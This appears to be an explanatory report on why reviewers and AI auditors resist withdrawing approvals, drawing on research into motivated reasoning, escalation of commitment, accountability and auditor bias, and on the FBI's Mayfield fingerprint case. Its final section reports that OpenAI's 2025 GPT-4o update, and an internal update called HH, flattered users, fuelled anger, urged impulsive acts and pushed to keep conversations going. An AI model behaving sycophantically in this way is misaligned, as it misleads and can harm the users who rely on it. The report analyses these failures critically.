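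People can discount evidence this way without a motive. The economist Michael Thaler uses the same rule in logarithmic form, where the power becomes a multiplier on the weight of the evidence. A multiplier below 1 is called *conservatism*. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) notes that experiments that give people partly informative good and bad news have consistently found that they revise their beliefs too little. The strength of the evidence matters too. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A reviewer who underreacts to a strong finding may therefore do the same with all strong evidence, including evidence they welcome.

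Unequal treatment is a better sign of a motive. Suppose the hospital's report arrives with a reassuring test result that is four times as likely if the checker is safe. The two cancel out, so a fair reviewer stays at 5%, and so does one who discounts both equally. But a reviewer who discounts only the hospital's report ends up at 2%, more confident in the approval even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

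### Several findings, each dismissed alone

Suppose two more hospitals report faults, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the three reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, and the odds that the checker is unsafe become 64:19. The table shows how three reviewers, each with a threshold of 9%, would respond.

| Reports so far | Full weight | Discounted, with a running total | Discounted, starting from 5% each time |
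|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 46% | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 77% | 15% | 7% |

The reviewer in the third column discounts the evidence heavily but still withdraws the approval after the second report. The reviewer in the last column applies the same discount but forgets each report after dismissing it, so they are as confident when the third hospital reports as they were when the first did, and they never withdraw the approval.

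People who give every finding its full weight can make this mistake too. With these odds and costs, a single finding needs a ratio of at least 1.9 to justify withdrawing the approval. A reviewer who receives two findings with a ratio of 1.8 can correctly decide that neither is enough alone, although together they are, because they raise the chance to about 15%. Findings tend to arrive months apart, and perhaps go to different people, so an organisation could easily make a reasonable decision about each one and still keep an approval it should have withdrawn.

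The multiplication works only if the findings are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. If all three hospitals used the same faulty software to export their records, the second and third reports might add no evidence, leaving the chance at 17%. A reviewer who dismisses later reports as duplicates should therefore be able to name the shared cause.

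### Why motives are hard to detect

The example is simple because the likelihood ratio is known. In real reviews people disagree about it, which makes it hard to tell a wish from a belief. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard kinds of experiment often fail to separate wishes from beliefs. In *outcome switching*, researchers describe a study with the same methods to everyone, but give some people a conclusion that suits their politics and others one that doesn't. In *party cues*, everyone reads the same information, but researchers vary which political side endorses it. When people prefer the version that suits their side, researchers have often concluded that those people were reasoning towards the answer they wanted.

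But switching a study's conclusion changes how much it surprises people as well as whether they like it. Supporters of the death penalty who read that it fails to deter murder will find this unwelcome, and also surprising if they have read a lot of evidence on the other side. They might give the study a low rating for either reason. A party's endorsement is also informative, at least to people who think their party is usually right. Random assignment can't separate the effects of preference and surprise, because the assigned text changes both.

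The objection affects a large body of evidence. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled experiments, most of which used these designs, and found an average partisan bias of r = 0.245, with little difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). If Tappin and colleagues are right, an unknown part of that figure reflects what people already believed. The same could be true of Hemesath and Tepe's experiments with performance tables, where people who struggled with the arithmetic may have guessed from what they thought they knew about AI.

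The problem is also mathematical. Little's *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* models people who want to be accurate but would also like to reach a particular conclusion. For every such person, we can imagine another who has no such wish but starts with different beliefs and reaches the same conclusion from any evidence. In Halloran's case, a reviewer who starts at 5% and discounts the hospital's report reaches 7%, and so does one who starts at 2% and gives it full weight. A written record that Halloran started at 5% would rule out the second explanation, but Halloran might still sincerely believe that the report was weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.5.

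Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, similarly concluded that the results of research into climate opinions fit motivated reasoning no better than they fit people who try to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible.

### Experiments that separate wishes from beliefs

Thaler addressed this by giving people a message that provided no evidence about whether its source was reliable. Participants guessed a number, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, choosing a value they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then read either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants had to estimate the probability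 that it came from True News. Because they considered both directions equally likely, the message had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and neither their earlier beliefs nor conservatism could give them a reason to trust one direction more than the other.

The roughly 1,000 American participants nevertheless rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was significant on eight of nine political topics, and Thaler found it again in a new sample a year later. Participants also put more trust in messages that said they had outperformed others, which is closer to the situation of an auditor whose competence is in question.

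Thaler considered other explanations, including that people misreported their first guess or moved towards their party's view after thinking longer. The second is unlikely because people spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds).

The distortion was small: people trusted unwelcome messages about 5 points less than messages on neutral topics, which is roughly the effect of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If Halloran discounted the hospital's report by that much, its likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 3.3 and the chance would be 15% instead of 17%, so the approval would still be withdrawn. A bias of this size changes a decision only when the evidence is close to the threshold. The bias could be larger in an auditor who risks losing a client.

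A second approach is to hide a study's result from reviewers until they have judged its methods. Celniker (2022) tested this in four experiments with 4,010 people, reported in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*. Some participants judged a study's methods before learning what it had found, and others judged them afterwards. In the last experiment, 1,762 people rated a review of 51 experiments on political bias, which supposedly showed either that liberals were more biased or that conservatives were. Participants used seven-point scales to answer specific questions, such as whether the sample was large enough and whether the comparison groups were appropriate.

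Liberal-leaning people who knew that the study had found liberals more biased rated its methods 0.81 points lower than liberal-leaning people who hadn't seen the result. Among conservative-leaning people, knowing the opposite result lowered ratings by 0.59 points. Agreeable results barely raised ratings, so the bias consisted mainly of lower ratings for unwelcome results. People who were more confident in their earlier beliefs showed more of this bias, but only when they knew the result.

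Liberal-leaning participants rated the study somewhat higher even without knowing its result, perhaps because they trusted science more. That difference would have skewed a simpler experiment, but it doesn't affect the conclusion here because Celniker compared people with similar views who did and didn't know the result.

A third test varies the order in which people see evidence. Someone who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same final belief in any order, but a wish can distort only how a person reads evidence they see after acquiring the wish. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used real US ballot proposals. In their first study, participants learned which party's supporters backed a proposal either before or after reading arguments about it. The endorsements strongly influenced how people said they would vote, but the order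 made no difference, so the study found no evidence that party loyalty distorted how people read the arguments.

In the second study, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against. The gap was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. An auditor who reads a finding while preparing to defend the approval to a client is in much the same position as this second group. It would be safer for auditors to read the finding before they learn which position they have to defend.

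Together, these experiments show that motives can distort judgment, but not that they usually explain a disagreement. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) similarly concludes that the wider research doesn't justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. There is also little sign that clever people are more biased because they are better at explaining evidence away. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found that more analytical thinkers ended up closer to an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. Analytical thinking slightly increased the bias in one of Celniker's experiments and made no difference in the next. An outsider who knows only that an auditor has rejected a finding should not assume bias.

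### When a belief may lower trust in the source

According to Celniker, Jonathan Baron and John Jost argue that someone who is confident that a claim is true can reasonably think less of a study that contradicts it. Halloran might likewise reason that because the checker is almost certainly safe, a hospital that reports a serious fault has probably made a mistake. This reasoning can be sound, but it is easy to take too far.

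Suppose half of all hospitals test carefully and report a fault exactly when there is one. The other half are careless and report a fault one time in three, whether or not the checker is safe. A randomly chosen hospital will then report a fault with probability 2/3 (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) if the checker is unsafe and 1/6 (½ × 0 + ½ × ⅓) if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 4, as before.

Before the report, Halloran thinks there is a 50% chance that this hospital is careful. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives 13%, because the checker had a 95% chance of being safe, which made a false alarm from a careless hospital more likely than a true alarm. Halloran is right to trust the hospital less because of what it reported. But the ratio of 4 already accounts for careless hospitals, so this loss of trust does not lower the 17% chance that the checker is unsafe.

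Halloran would be wrong to use the new figure of 13% to weigh the same report again. The ratio would fall to 1.45, the chance that the checker is unsafe would be 7%, and the approval would stay. But this would count the March evidence twice, first in the starting odds and then to discredit the hospital. The result is almost the same as with the power of 0.3, although every step seems reasonable.

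Under Kahan's rule, reviewers should base the likelihood ratio on valid criteria that don't depend on what they already believe. A reviewer shows confirmation bias when an existing belief influences the ratio, and motivated reasoning when a desired conclusion does. The hospital example follows this rule if the figures for careful and careless hospitals come from knowledge about hospitals, such as their past error rates, and not from confidence in the checker.

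Lower trust in a hospital should also be temporary. If a second hospital independently reports a fault, the chance that the first one was careful rises from 13% to 34%. After a third report it is 58%, higher than at the start. A reviewer who dismissed the first hospital and closed the file would miss this increase.

Baron and Jost's argument is much weaker for features of a test that anyone can inspect, such as its sample size. Celniker points out that a sample doesn't become too small because its result is unwelcome. Halloran may suspect a hidden error in a test with a surprising result, but can't fairly object that the hospital tried only 300 drug pairs when 300 were enough for the approval in March.

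Such doubts can be sincere and still come from wishful thinking. Little models how a desired conclusion can affect beliefs about connected matters in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, such as the quality and bias of a newspaper that reports on a favoured politician. Similarly, a reviewer who wants the checker to be safe may come to believe that the hospital is careless. One way to check is to see whether the reviewer also distrusts the hospital's good news. If Halloran dismisses this hospital's report of a fault but keeps quoting its praise for the checker, the hospital's carelessness is not the real reason for dismissing the report.

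### Tests an outsider can apply

*Would the reviewer have accepted the same method if the result had favoured the approval?* Sometimes the files contain the answer, as when Halloran demanded the technical record from the pharmacist but not from the developer. A single case may have an innocent explanation, so it is better to compare a reviewer's requests for extra records or repeat tests over several years, using favourable and unfavourable findings that were about equally surprising.

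If the files contain no comparable case, the organisation can create one by copying Celniker's design. It can remove the result from the finding, ask a colleague to rate the method on specific points, and compare the ratings with the reviewer's own. This works only if the colleague can't guess the result, which is hard to ensure when people mostly write reports because something has gone wrong. Mixing in some methods from favourable reports would help. Blind rating may have less effect on the final decision than on the ratings. Celniker's blinded participants found unwelcome results more credible, but in most of the experiments they didn't change their beliefs significantly more than unblinded participants did.

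Standing by an earlier approval is more reasonable if the reviewer set the standard of proof beforehand. People who choose criteria late can fit them to the answer they want. Celniker cites a hiring study by Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) in which evaluators gave more weight to experience or education depending on which one their preferred candidate had. Some scientific journals guard against this with *registered reports*, where they judge a study's methods and agree to publish it before anyone knows the results.

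Halloran could do something similar in March by recording three things: the estimated chance that the checker is unsafe, how much worse one mistake would be than the other, and the kinds of finding that would end the approval. For example, Halloran might commit to withdrawing the approval if an independent tester can reproduce a miss on any of the 300 pairs. If Halloran then demands two testers in October, an outsider can ask what has changed. There may be a good reason, since nobody can foresee every kind of fault and some standards turn out to be badly drafted. But a fair change should apply to the old evidence too. If the March test would also have failed the new standard, Halloran can't use that standard to save the approval.

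An outsider can check whether a reviewer is accumulating evidence by asking for the reviewer's estimate after every finding, including those that didn't change the decision. If Halloran has dismissed three independent reports for three different reasons and still puts the chance at 5%, each reason has to be strong enough to make its report worthless as evidence. The outsider should judge those reasons by what Halloran knew at the time, since later harm makes an early warning look clearer than it was.

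## Why is it hard for reviewers to withdraw their own approval?

A reviewer who resists a finding more than the evidence justifies may be trying to prove an earlier decision right, preparing to justify themselves to someone, protecting an income or avoiding blame. These pressures often have the same effect, but they call for different remedies. The evidence about them comes from business experiments, financial auditing and forensic science, not from reviews of AI systems, so applying it to AI auditors takes some guesswork.

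### Proving the first decision right

Research on escalation of commitment began with a role-playing experiment. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 business students to imagine that they ran the finances of a company with falling profits. Some of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for development, and wrote a short justification. The others learned that somebody else had made this choice. Both groups saw the results for the five years after the choice and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Within each group, half saw the chosen division recover and half saw it keep losing money.

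The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Somebody else | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Only students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it much more than half of the money. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that they spent more in the hope of proving their first decision sound. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be to recommend yet another repair while the system stays in use.

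The result has been hard to reproduce. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, excluding those who had answered suspiciously quickly or slowly. These participants gave somewhat more money to successful divisions than to failing ones. Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no significant difference (p = 0.83), even when the division had done badly (p = 0.70). The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's and had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two groups (d = 0.26). But Staw's effect appeared only when people were responsible for a choice that had failed, and detecting a combined effect like this takes a larger sample than detecting a simple difference.

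The Polish team also left out the written justification, because they thought it would make escalation hard to separate from better memory of the case. That may matter a lot for auditors, since an approval nearly always comes with written reasons. If people escalate mainly after defending a choice in writing, Staw's version is closer to an audit than the replication is. Comparing the two studies can't show whether they do, because the studies also differ in country, decade and type of participant.

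Other attempts have had mixed results. According to the review of earlier work in Economics and Business Review, researchers found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing task, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's (2022) results were also mixed when they returned to Staw's experiment. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled research on the many conditions that might cause escalation and compared the theories behind them. Rival explanations to self-justification include a dislike of wasting money or time that can't be recovered (the *sunk cost* effect) and an urge to act after bad news. A meta-analysis reflects any bias in what journals chose to publish, so it can't make up for later failed replications.

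The sunk cost research suggests a useful check. Białek and his colleagues cite a 2019 article on doctors who continue a failing treatment although they would not start it for another patient with identical symptoms. Halloran, the reviewer of the prescription checker, could similarly ask whether the checker would pass if it were submitted for the first time today, with October's complaints already in the file. If it would not, Halloran needs a reason to keep the approval other than the fact that it was already granted. Pharmacies' reliance on the checker may be such a reason, because taking it away now could do harm that refusing it in March would not have done.

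### Having to answer for a decision

Regulators and companies often respond to a poor audit by demanding that auditors justify themselves more. This can improve an auditor's thinking or make it worse, depending largely on when the demand comes.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously. The rest expected to explain and justify their views to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew this person was liberal, some knew the person was conservative, and some didn't know the person's views. Half of all the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and the other half stated a position first.

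The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between the horror of certain crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a person had to connect the two sides in some way, such as by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes and only when guilt was beyond doubt.

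The results supported three predictions:

- People who knew their audience's views and had not yet taken a position moved towards those views.
- People who did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections.
- People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it, which Tetlock and colleagues call *defensive bolstering*.

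The same demand can therefore have opposite effects on Halloran in March and October. In March, Halloran doesn't know what a critic will say, and so has good reason to look for weaknesses in the test. By October, Halloran has signed the approval, and a request to explain it encourages Halloran to list reasons why it was right.

Tetlock traced the defensive reaction to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own conduct. In an interview with Beck (2017), he linked it to being accountable for something one can no longer change. A signed approval is a little different because the reviewer can withdraw it, though they can't change the fact that they signed it.

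The 1989 experiment is good evidence that people prepare a defence after they commit themselves, but its relevance to auditors is limited. It measured how complex people's thoughts were, which does not show whether those thoughts were correct. Nobody received new evidence against their position, so the experiment also does not show whether people would keep to their defence after a strong finding.

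Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, reports that accountability made people in a simulated murder trial rely less on their first impressions, but only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. A National Academies text that reviews the wider research lists several benefits of accountability, including better-calibrated probabilities and more serious attention to evidence against one's hypothesis. It also lists harms, such as greater defensiveness and stronger commitment to sunk costs.

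In their review "Accounting for the effects of accountability", Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability is most likely to prompt self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, value accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached their judgment than what it was.

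An original reviewer does not meet most of these conditions when a finding reverses the approval. The reviewer gave the opinion months ago and usually knows the audience's views. The developer wants to keep the approval, and the journalist or hospital that reported the fault wants it withdrawn.

The distinction between process and outcome is perhaps the easiest to use. *Outcome accountability* means that superiors judge a reviewer by how the decision turned out. If the checker proves unsafe, the March approval counts against Halloran however thorough the testing was, so Halloran can keep a good record only by arguing that the checker is safe. *Process accountability* means that superiors judge how the reviewer reached the decision. Halloran can then concede that the checker misses dangerous pairs and still defend the test as a fair sample that happened to contain none of them. Simonson and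 Staw (1992) found that people were less committed to a losing investment when they expected others to judge their decision process rather than its results.

Process accountability has a drawback too. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied how both kinds of accountability relate to two opposite errors, following rules too closely and departing from them too far. An AI auditor whose employer looks only at procedure might complete a checklist and ignore a serious fault that it doesn't mention. A good process is also harder to define in AI auditing than in accounting. An employer could reduce the problem by counting how auditors respond to later findings as part of the process, so that ignoring a complaint is bad work even if the complaint turns out to be mistaken.

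### The client who pays

An auditor with a paying client has a financial reason to keep an approval in place, but few auditors would say that it influences them. They could be sincere and still be influenced if their motivated reasoning is unconscious.

Journal of Accountancy's *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (2019) names keeping good client relations and meeting tight budgets as goals that can bias how an auditor reads evidence. For example, an auditor who has already spent too many hours on part of an audit may be convinced by the client's explanation of an odd figure without checking it. In 2017 the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors of listed American companies, reported that some auditors had looked only for evidence that supported management. Research cited in the article suggests that up to a third of auditors may not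 always check a client's explanation of an unexpected problem.

These failures mostly concern first approvals. The inspectors also could not observe motives, and a tired, badly trained or trusting auditor could have left the same gaps in the file. Experiments have come closer to isolating the conflict of interest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in "Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias", found that people's judgments shifted towards the interests of the side they were affiliated with. The shift persisted when the researchers paid them to give objective judgments in private, which suggests that they were not merely saying what their side wanted to hear.

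That result suggests a limit to what fines and bonuses can do. They can discourage an auditor from signing a report the auditor knows is false, but they do much less to prevent a mistaken report the auditor sincerely believes. The Illinois audit law bars fees that depend on the audit's outcome, but an auditor may still hope to win next year's contract. Rotating auditors regularly is one way to remove that incentive.

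Asking for a more thorough judgment can also backfire. American regulators began requiring auditors to assess the quality of a client's accounting methods, not just whether the rules allowed them, in the hope that auditors would become less willing to accept aggressive methods. Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003) tested this in an experiment with auditors. The quality assessment made auditors who were strongly committed to reaching the client's preferred answer more likely to judge the client's method the most appropriate, apparently because the extra work gave them more material to justify it. An AI company that asks the original reviewer for a fuller written assessment of a finding could get the same result.

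Auditors may start out unbiased. Garza, Fitzgerald and Smith found that most auditors recognised at first that an item management wanted to put in the accounts was unreasonable, but many of the same auditors later judged it acceptable to record. The researchers suggest that this reconciles auditors' insistence that clients don't sway them with sceptics' belief that clients do. Auditors with higher cognitive ability resisted for longer, but only when they put deliberate effort into the problem. More agreeable auditors tended to give in, while conscientiousness made no difference. Surprisingly, auditors who identified more strongly with their profession were also less persistent.

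If AI auditors behave similarly, the danger comes in the days between reading a finding and deciding what to do. Suppose Halloran reads the pharmacist's log on Monday and calls the missed brand names a serious fault. By Friday, after several calls with the developer, Halloran calls them an edge case. The developer may have made a good argument, or Halloran may just have grown used to the developer's view. A dated note of Monday's judgment would let a colleague ask which new fact explains the change.

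Calling a real error unimportant is a familiar way to avoid a reversal in financial reporting. An error in a company's accounts is *material* if a reasonable investor would consider it important. If published accounts contain a material error, the company has to correct and reissue them, and investors can no longer rely on the auditor's earlier opinion. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. If the error was immaterial to those accounts, the company can make a "little r" restatement, which corrects the old figures the next time it reports and attracts much less attention. An immaterial error is therefore easier for both the company and its auditor.

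In a March 2022 statement called "Assessing Materiality", Paul Munter, then acting chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned companies, auditors and audit committees to put aside biases that a reasonable investor would not share. He listed possible sources of bias, including damage to a company's reputation, a lower share price and executives having to give back pay. He also noted that "little r" corrections had grown from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. That trend doesn't prove bias, because better accounting controls could have made serious errors rarer. Munter was judging from the arguments he had seen as a regulator, and he didn't estimate how many were biased.

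AI reviewers have more room for this kind of argument than accountants, who can at least compare an error with the company's profit. The importance of the checker's brand-name fault depends on how often pharmacists type brand names, how many of them would spot the danger themselves and how badly patients would be hurt. Halloran could choose a convenient assumption about each of these without disputing any entry in the log. Halloran could also settle those assumptions in the March record.

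### Fear of blame

Withdrawing an approval draws attention to the person who gave it. Colleagues and lawyers will ask why the reviewer missed the fault, and they will already know about the fault when they ask. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds nothing to what the decision-maker could have known. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people read about medical decisions and other gambles along with their outcomes, and rated the same decision as better when it had turned out well.

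A bad outcome may still be legitimate evidence against a reviewer. Suppose that one AI approval in ten is careless, and that a serious accident follows 30% of careless approvals but only 5% of careful ones. If all we know is that an accident happened, the chance that the approval was careless is 40% (0.03 ÷ 0.075). It is therefore fair to raise the estimate from 10% to 40% after the accident. Someone who raises it to 80% is blaming the reviewer for bad luck, and someone who stops at 20% is too lenient.

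In "Judging Audit Quality in Light of Adverse Outcomes", Peecher and Piercey (2008) compared people's judgments of auditors with a benchmark of this kind. They found that people were too harsh when the evidence made negligence fairly unlikely and too lenient when it made negligence likely. Auditors therefore have some reason to fear unfair blame, especially if they did careful work, though a careless auditor may be blamed less than the evidence warrants.

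This fear can lead a reviewer to keep an approval that should be withdrawn. Suppose that withdrawing the approval of the prescription checker would certainly cause Halloran one unit of embarrassment. Keeping it would cause none if the checker is safe and four units if it is unsafe and hurts somebody. After the hospital's report, the chance that the checker is unsafe is 17%, so Halloran can expect about 0.7 units of embarrassment from keeping the approval. Halloran is better off keeping it, although the harm to patients makes withdrawal the right choice when the chance is above 9%. On these figures, Halloran would not want to withdraw until the chance reached 25%.

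But the hospital's report is now in the file. If somebody is hurt, investigators will find that Halloran had a warning and did nothing. If that doubles the later penalty to eight units, keeping the approval carries an expected penalty of about 1.4 units, and fear of blame favours withdrawal. The same fear may make reviewers stubborn about vague rumours and quick to act on formal written warnings. It could also make them reluctant to receive warnings in writing. These predictions rest on arithmetic rather than evidence. Peecher and Piercey studied the people who judge auditors, so their experiments can't show how auditors respond to the prospect of being judged.

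An organisation can make it easier for reviewers to withdraw an approval. If Halloran's employer treats a prompt withdrawal as ordinary competent work and punishes only concealment or delay, withdrawing will still embarrass Halloran, but less. The employer has less control over how customers, journalists and courts respond.

### The FBI and the Madrid fingerprint

Laboratory experiments rarely follow a professional from signing a judgment to withdrawing it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) documents one such case in unusual detail. The FBI's examiners had signed a technical conclusion that other experts then disputed, although it was a fingerprint identification rather than an approval.

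On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for international help. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, ran one of the prints through a database, which returned 20 possible matches. On 19 March the FBI's laboratory identified the print as that of one of these candidates, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, who knew a colleague had already made the identification, verified it, and Michael Wieners, a unit chief, agreed.

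The whole upper left part of the print from the bag looked different from Mayfield's finger. FBI rules allowed an identification only if the examiner had a valid explanation for every difference, and the examiners decided that this part came from a separate touch, possibly by another person.

On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and reported the result as "negativo". The meaning was not entirely clear, because the Spanish used the word both for a definite mismatch and for an inconclusive comparison. Green and Wieners looked at the prints again. Wieners was still concerned about the upper left part and searched all ten of Mayfield's fingers for a match, but found none. Both men nevertheless kept to their explanation that this part came from a separate touch. On 15 April, before anyone at the FBI laboratory had found out why the Spanish disagreed,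 an FBI counterterrorism supervisor told colleagues that the laboratory was "absolutely confident" and would testify in any court.

Over the next two days, the Spanish examiners gave their reasons. They too had seen many similarities, but they had also found differences in the upper left part of the print and did not think a second touch explained them. The FBI sent Wieners to Madrid to discuss the disagreement, and Green prepared new charts for his presentation. The charts included several tiny details, such as pores and dots between ridges, that Green had not marked in March. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later found that none of the tiny details used to identify Mayfield corresponded to anything in the prints of the man who had touched the bag.

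At the meeting on 21 April, Wieners had an explanation for each difference the Spanish raised. The FBI's representative in Madrid wrote the next day that all the Spanish officials "seemed satisfied", although he later recalled that at least one examiner had expressly disagreed. Spanish officials who attended told investigators that nobody had accepted the FBI's conclusion and that they had only agreed to look again. The FBI repeated the more favourable account, and described the match as a "100% identification", in the sworn statement it gave a court on 6 May, when press inquiries prompted it to arrest Mayfield as a material witness.

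Meanwhile, three Spanish teams had re-examined the print and found differences from Mayfield's fingerprint they could not explain. The FBI's representative and the former head of the Spanish laboratory disagree about whether the FBI heard of this before 19 May. On 14 May, a Justice Department lawyer recorded the representative's view that the Spanish had probably realised their first report was wrong and had asked for more of Mayfield's prints "in order to save face".

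On 19 May, a court-appointed fingerprint expert testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print was that of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks.

Even then the laboratory did not withdraw the identification at once. Wieners soon believed that the print was Daoud's, but he doubted his own objectivity and kept his opinion to himself. Green still thought it was Mayfield's. Two other examiners suggested that each man might have made part of it. Wieners brought in another unit chief, Stephen Meagher, because Meagher had been the least involved, and on the morning of 24 May the laboratory declared that the print was of "no value" for identification. That was enough to withdraw the identification of Mayfield, but it also implied that the Spanish could not have identified Daoud. The FBI publicly blamed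 a substandard image, an explanation that the inspector general rejected. In mid-June, after visiting Madrid again and receiving better photographs, Meagher found 18 points of similarity with Daoud's finger and confirmed that the Spanish had been right.

The inspector general concluded that the laboratory had missed a chance in April to catch its error. It should have learned the full basis of the Spanish disagreement before reaffirming its own conclusion, and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to an answer. The inspector general also noted that each of the examiners' explanations for the differences was plausible, but that together they required too many rationalisations. For example, if five independent explanations each have an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 33% chance that all five are right.

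Some of this looks like defensive bolstering, particularly the renewed declaration of certainty and the extra details on the charts. However, the inspector general attributed the failure in April mainly to the laboratory's overconfidence in the superiority of its examiners, which could bias even a person who has no wish to protect an earlier decision. Another factor was that by April the examiners knew Mayfield was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist and had contacts with suspected ones. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

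The inspector general did not name money or fear of personal blame among the causes, and the FBI laboratory had no paying client to lose. In a phone call on 20 May, Wieners told a prosecutor that the laboratory would proceed cautiously because of the potential effect on the whole fingerprint industry, which hints at concern about reputation. But by then the laboratory was already re-examining the print, and caution was a sensible response to two conflicting identifications.

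The court's expert made the same mistake with no earlier conclusion of his own to defend, so an honest error over two very similar fingerprints is enough to explain the identification in March. A wish to stand by that identification could have mattered only afterwards, during the nearly six weeks between the Spanish report and the withdrawal.

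## What happened when approved AI systems were found wanting?

The FBI laboratory took almost six weeks to withdraw its identification of Brandon Mayfield after Spanish examiners first disputed it. In April 2025, OpenAI took four days to start withdrawing a faulty update to ChatGPT. New York City's consumer agency has agreed to improve its checks on AI hiring tools but has declined to fully investigate the possible violations that state auditors say it missed.

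Cases like these come from AI review itself, so they are closer to an auditor's work than experiments with students or moving dots. But they make a reviewer's motive much harder to isolate, because the reviewers were not assigned at random and outsiders rarely learn what a reviewer thought on first reading a finding. The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample, since they leave out findings that companies buried for good and may leave out those that companies quietly accepted and acted on.

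### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to it. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked the model against safety limits, and had experienced colleagues chat with it in what they called a "vibe check". They then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

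The April update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

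OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B testers seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the favourable results and a few testers' concerns. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

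Hindsight makes the testers' remark look more important than it may have seemed at the time. But the favourable evidence had a foreseeable weakness, because people tend to like flattery and a flattering model should therefore do well in an A/B test. Suppose that 90% of flattering updates and 75% of other updates would win one. Winning has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it slightly raises the chance that the update flatters people. Suppose also that expert testers would call 50% of flattering updates and 10% of the others a bit off, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. If one update in ten is flattering and the two kinds of evidence are independent, an update that wins its A/B test but seems a bit off to testers has a 40% chance of being flattering.

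These figures are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make the A/B test reassuring. The test was good evidence about whether users liked the update, but not about whether the update was good for them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four employees told them that people who tried a ChatGPT update, known internally as HH, were more likely to return daily. The return rate had become an important measure of success for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

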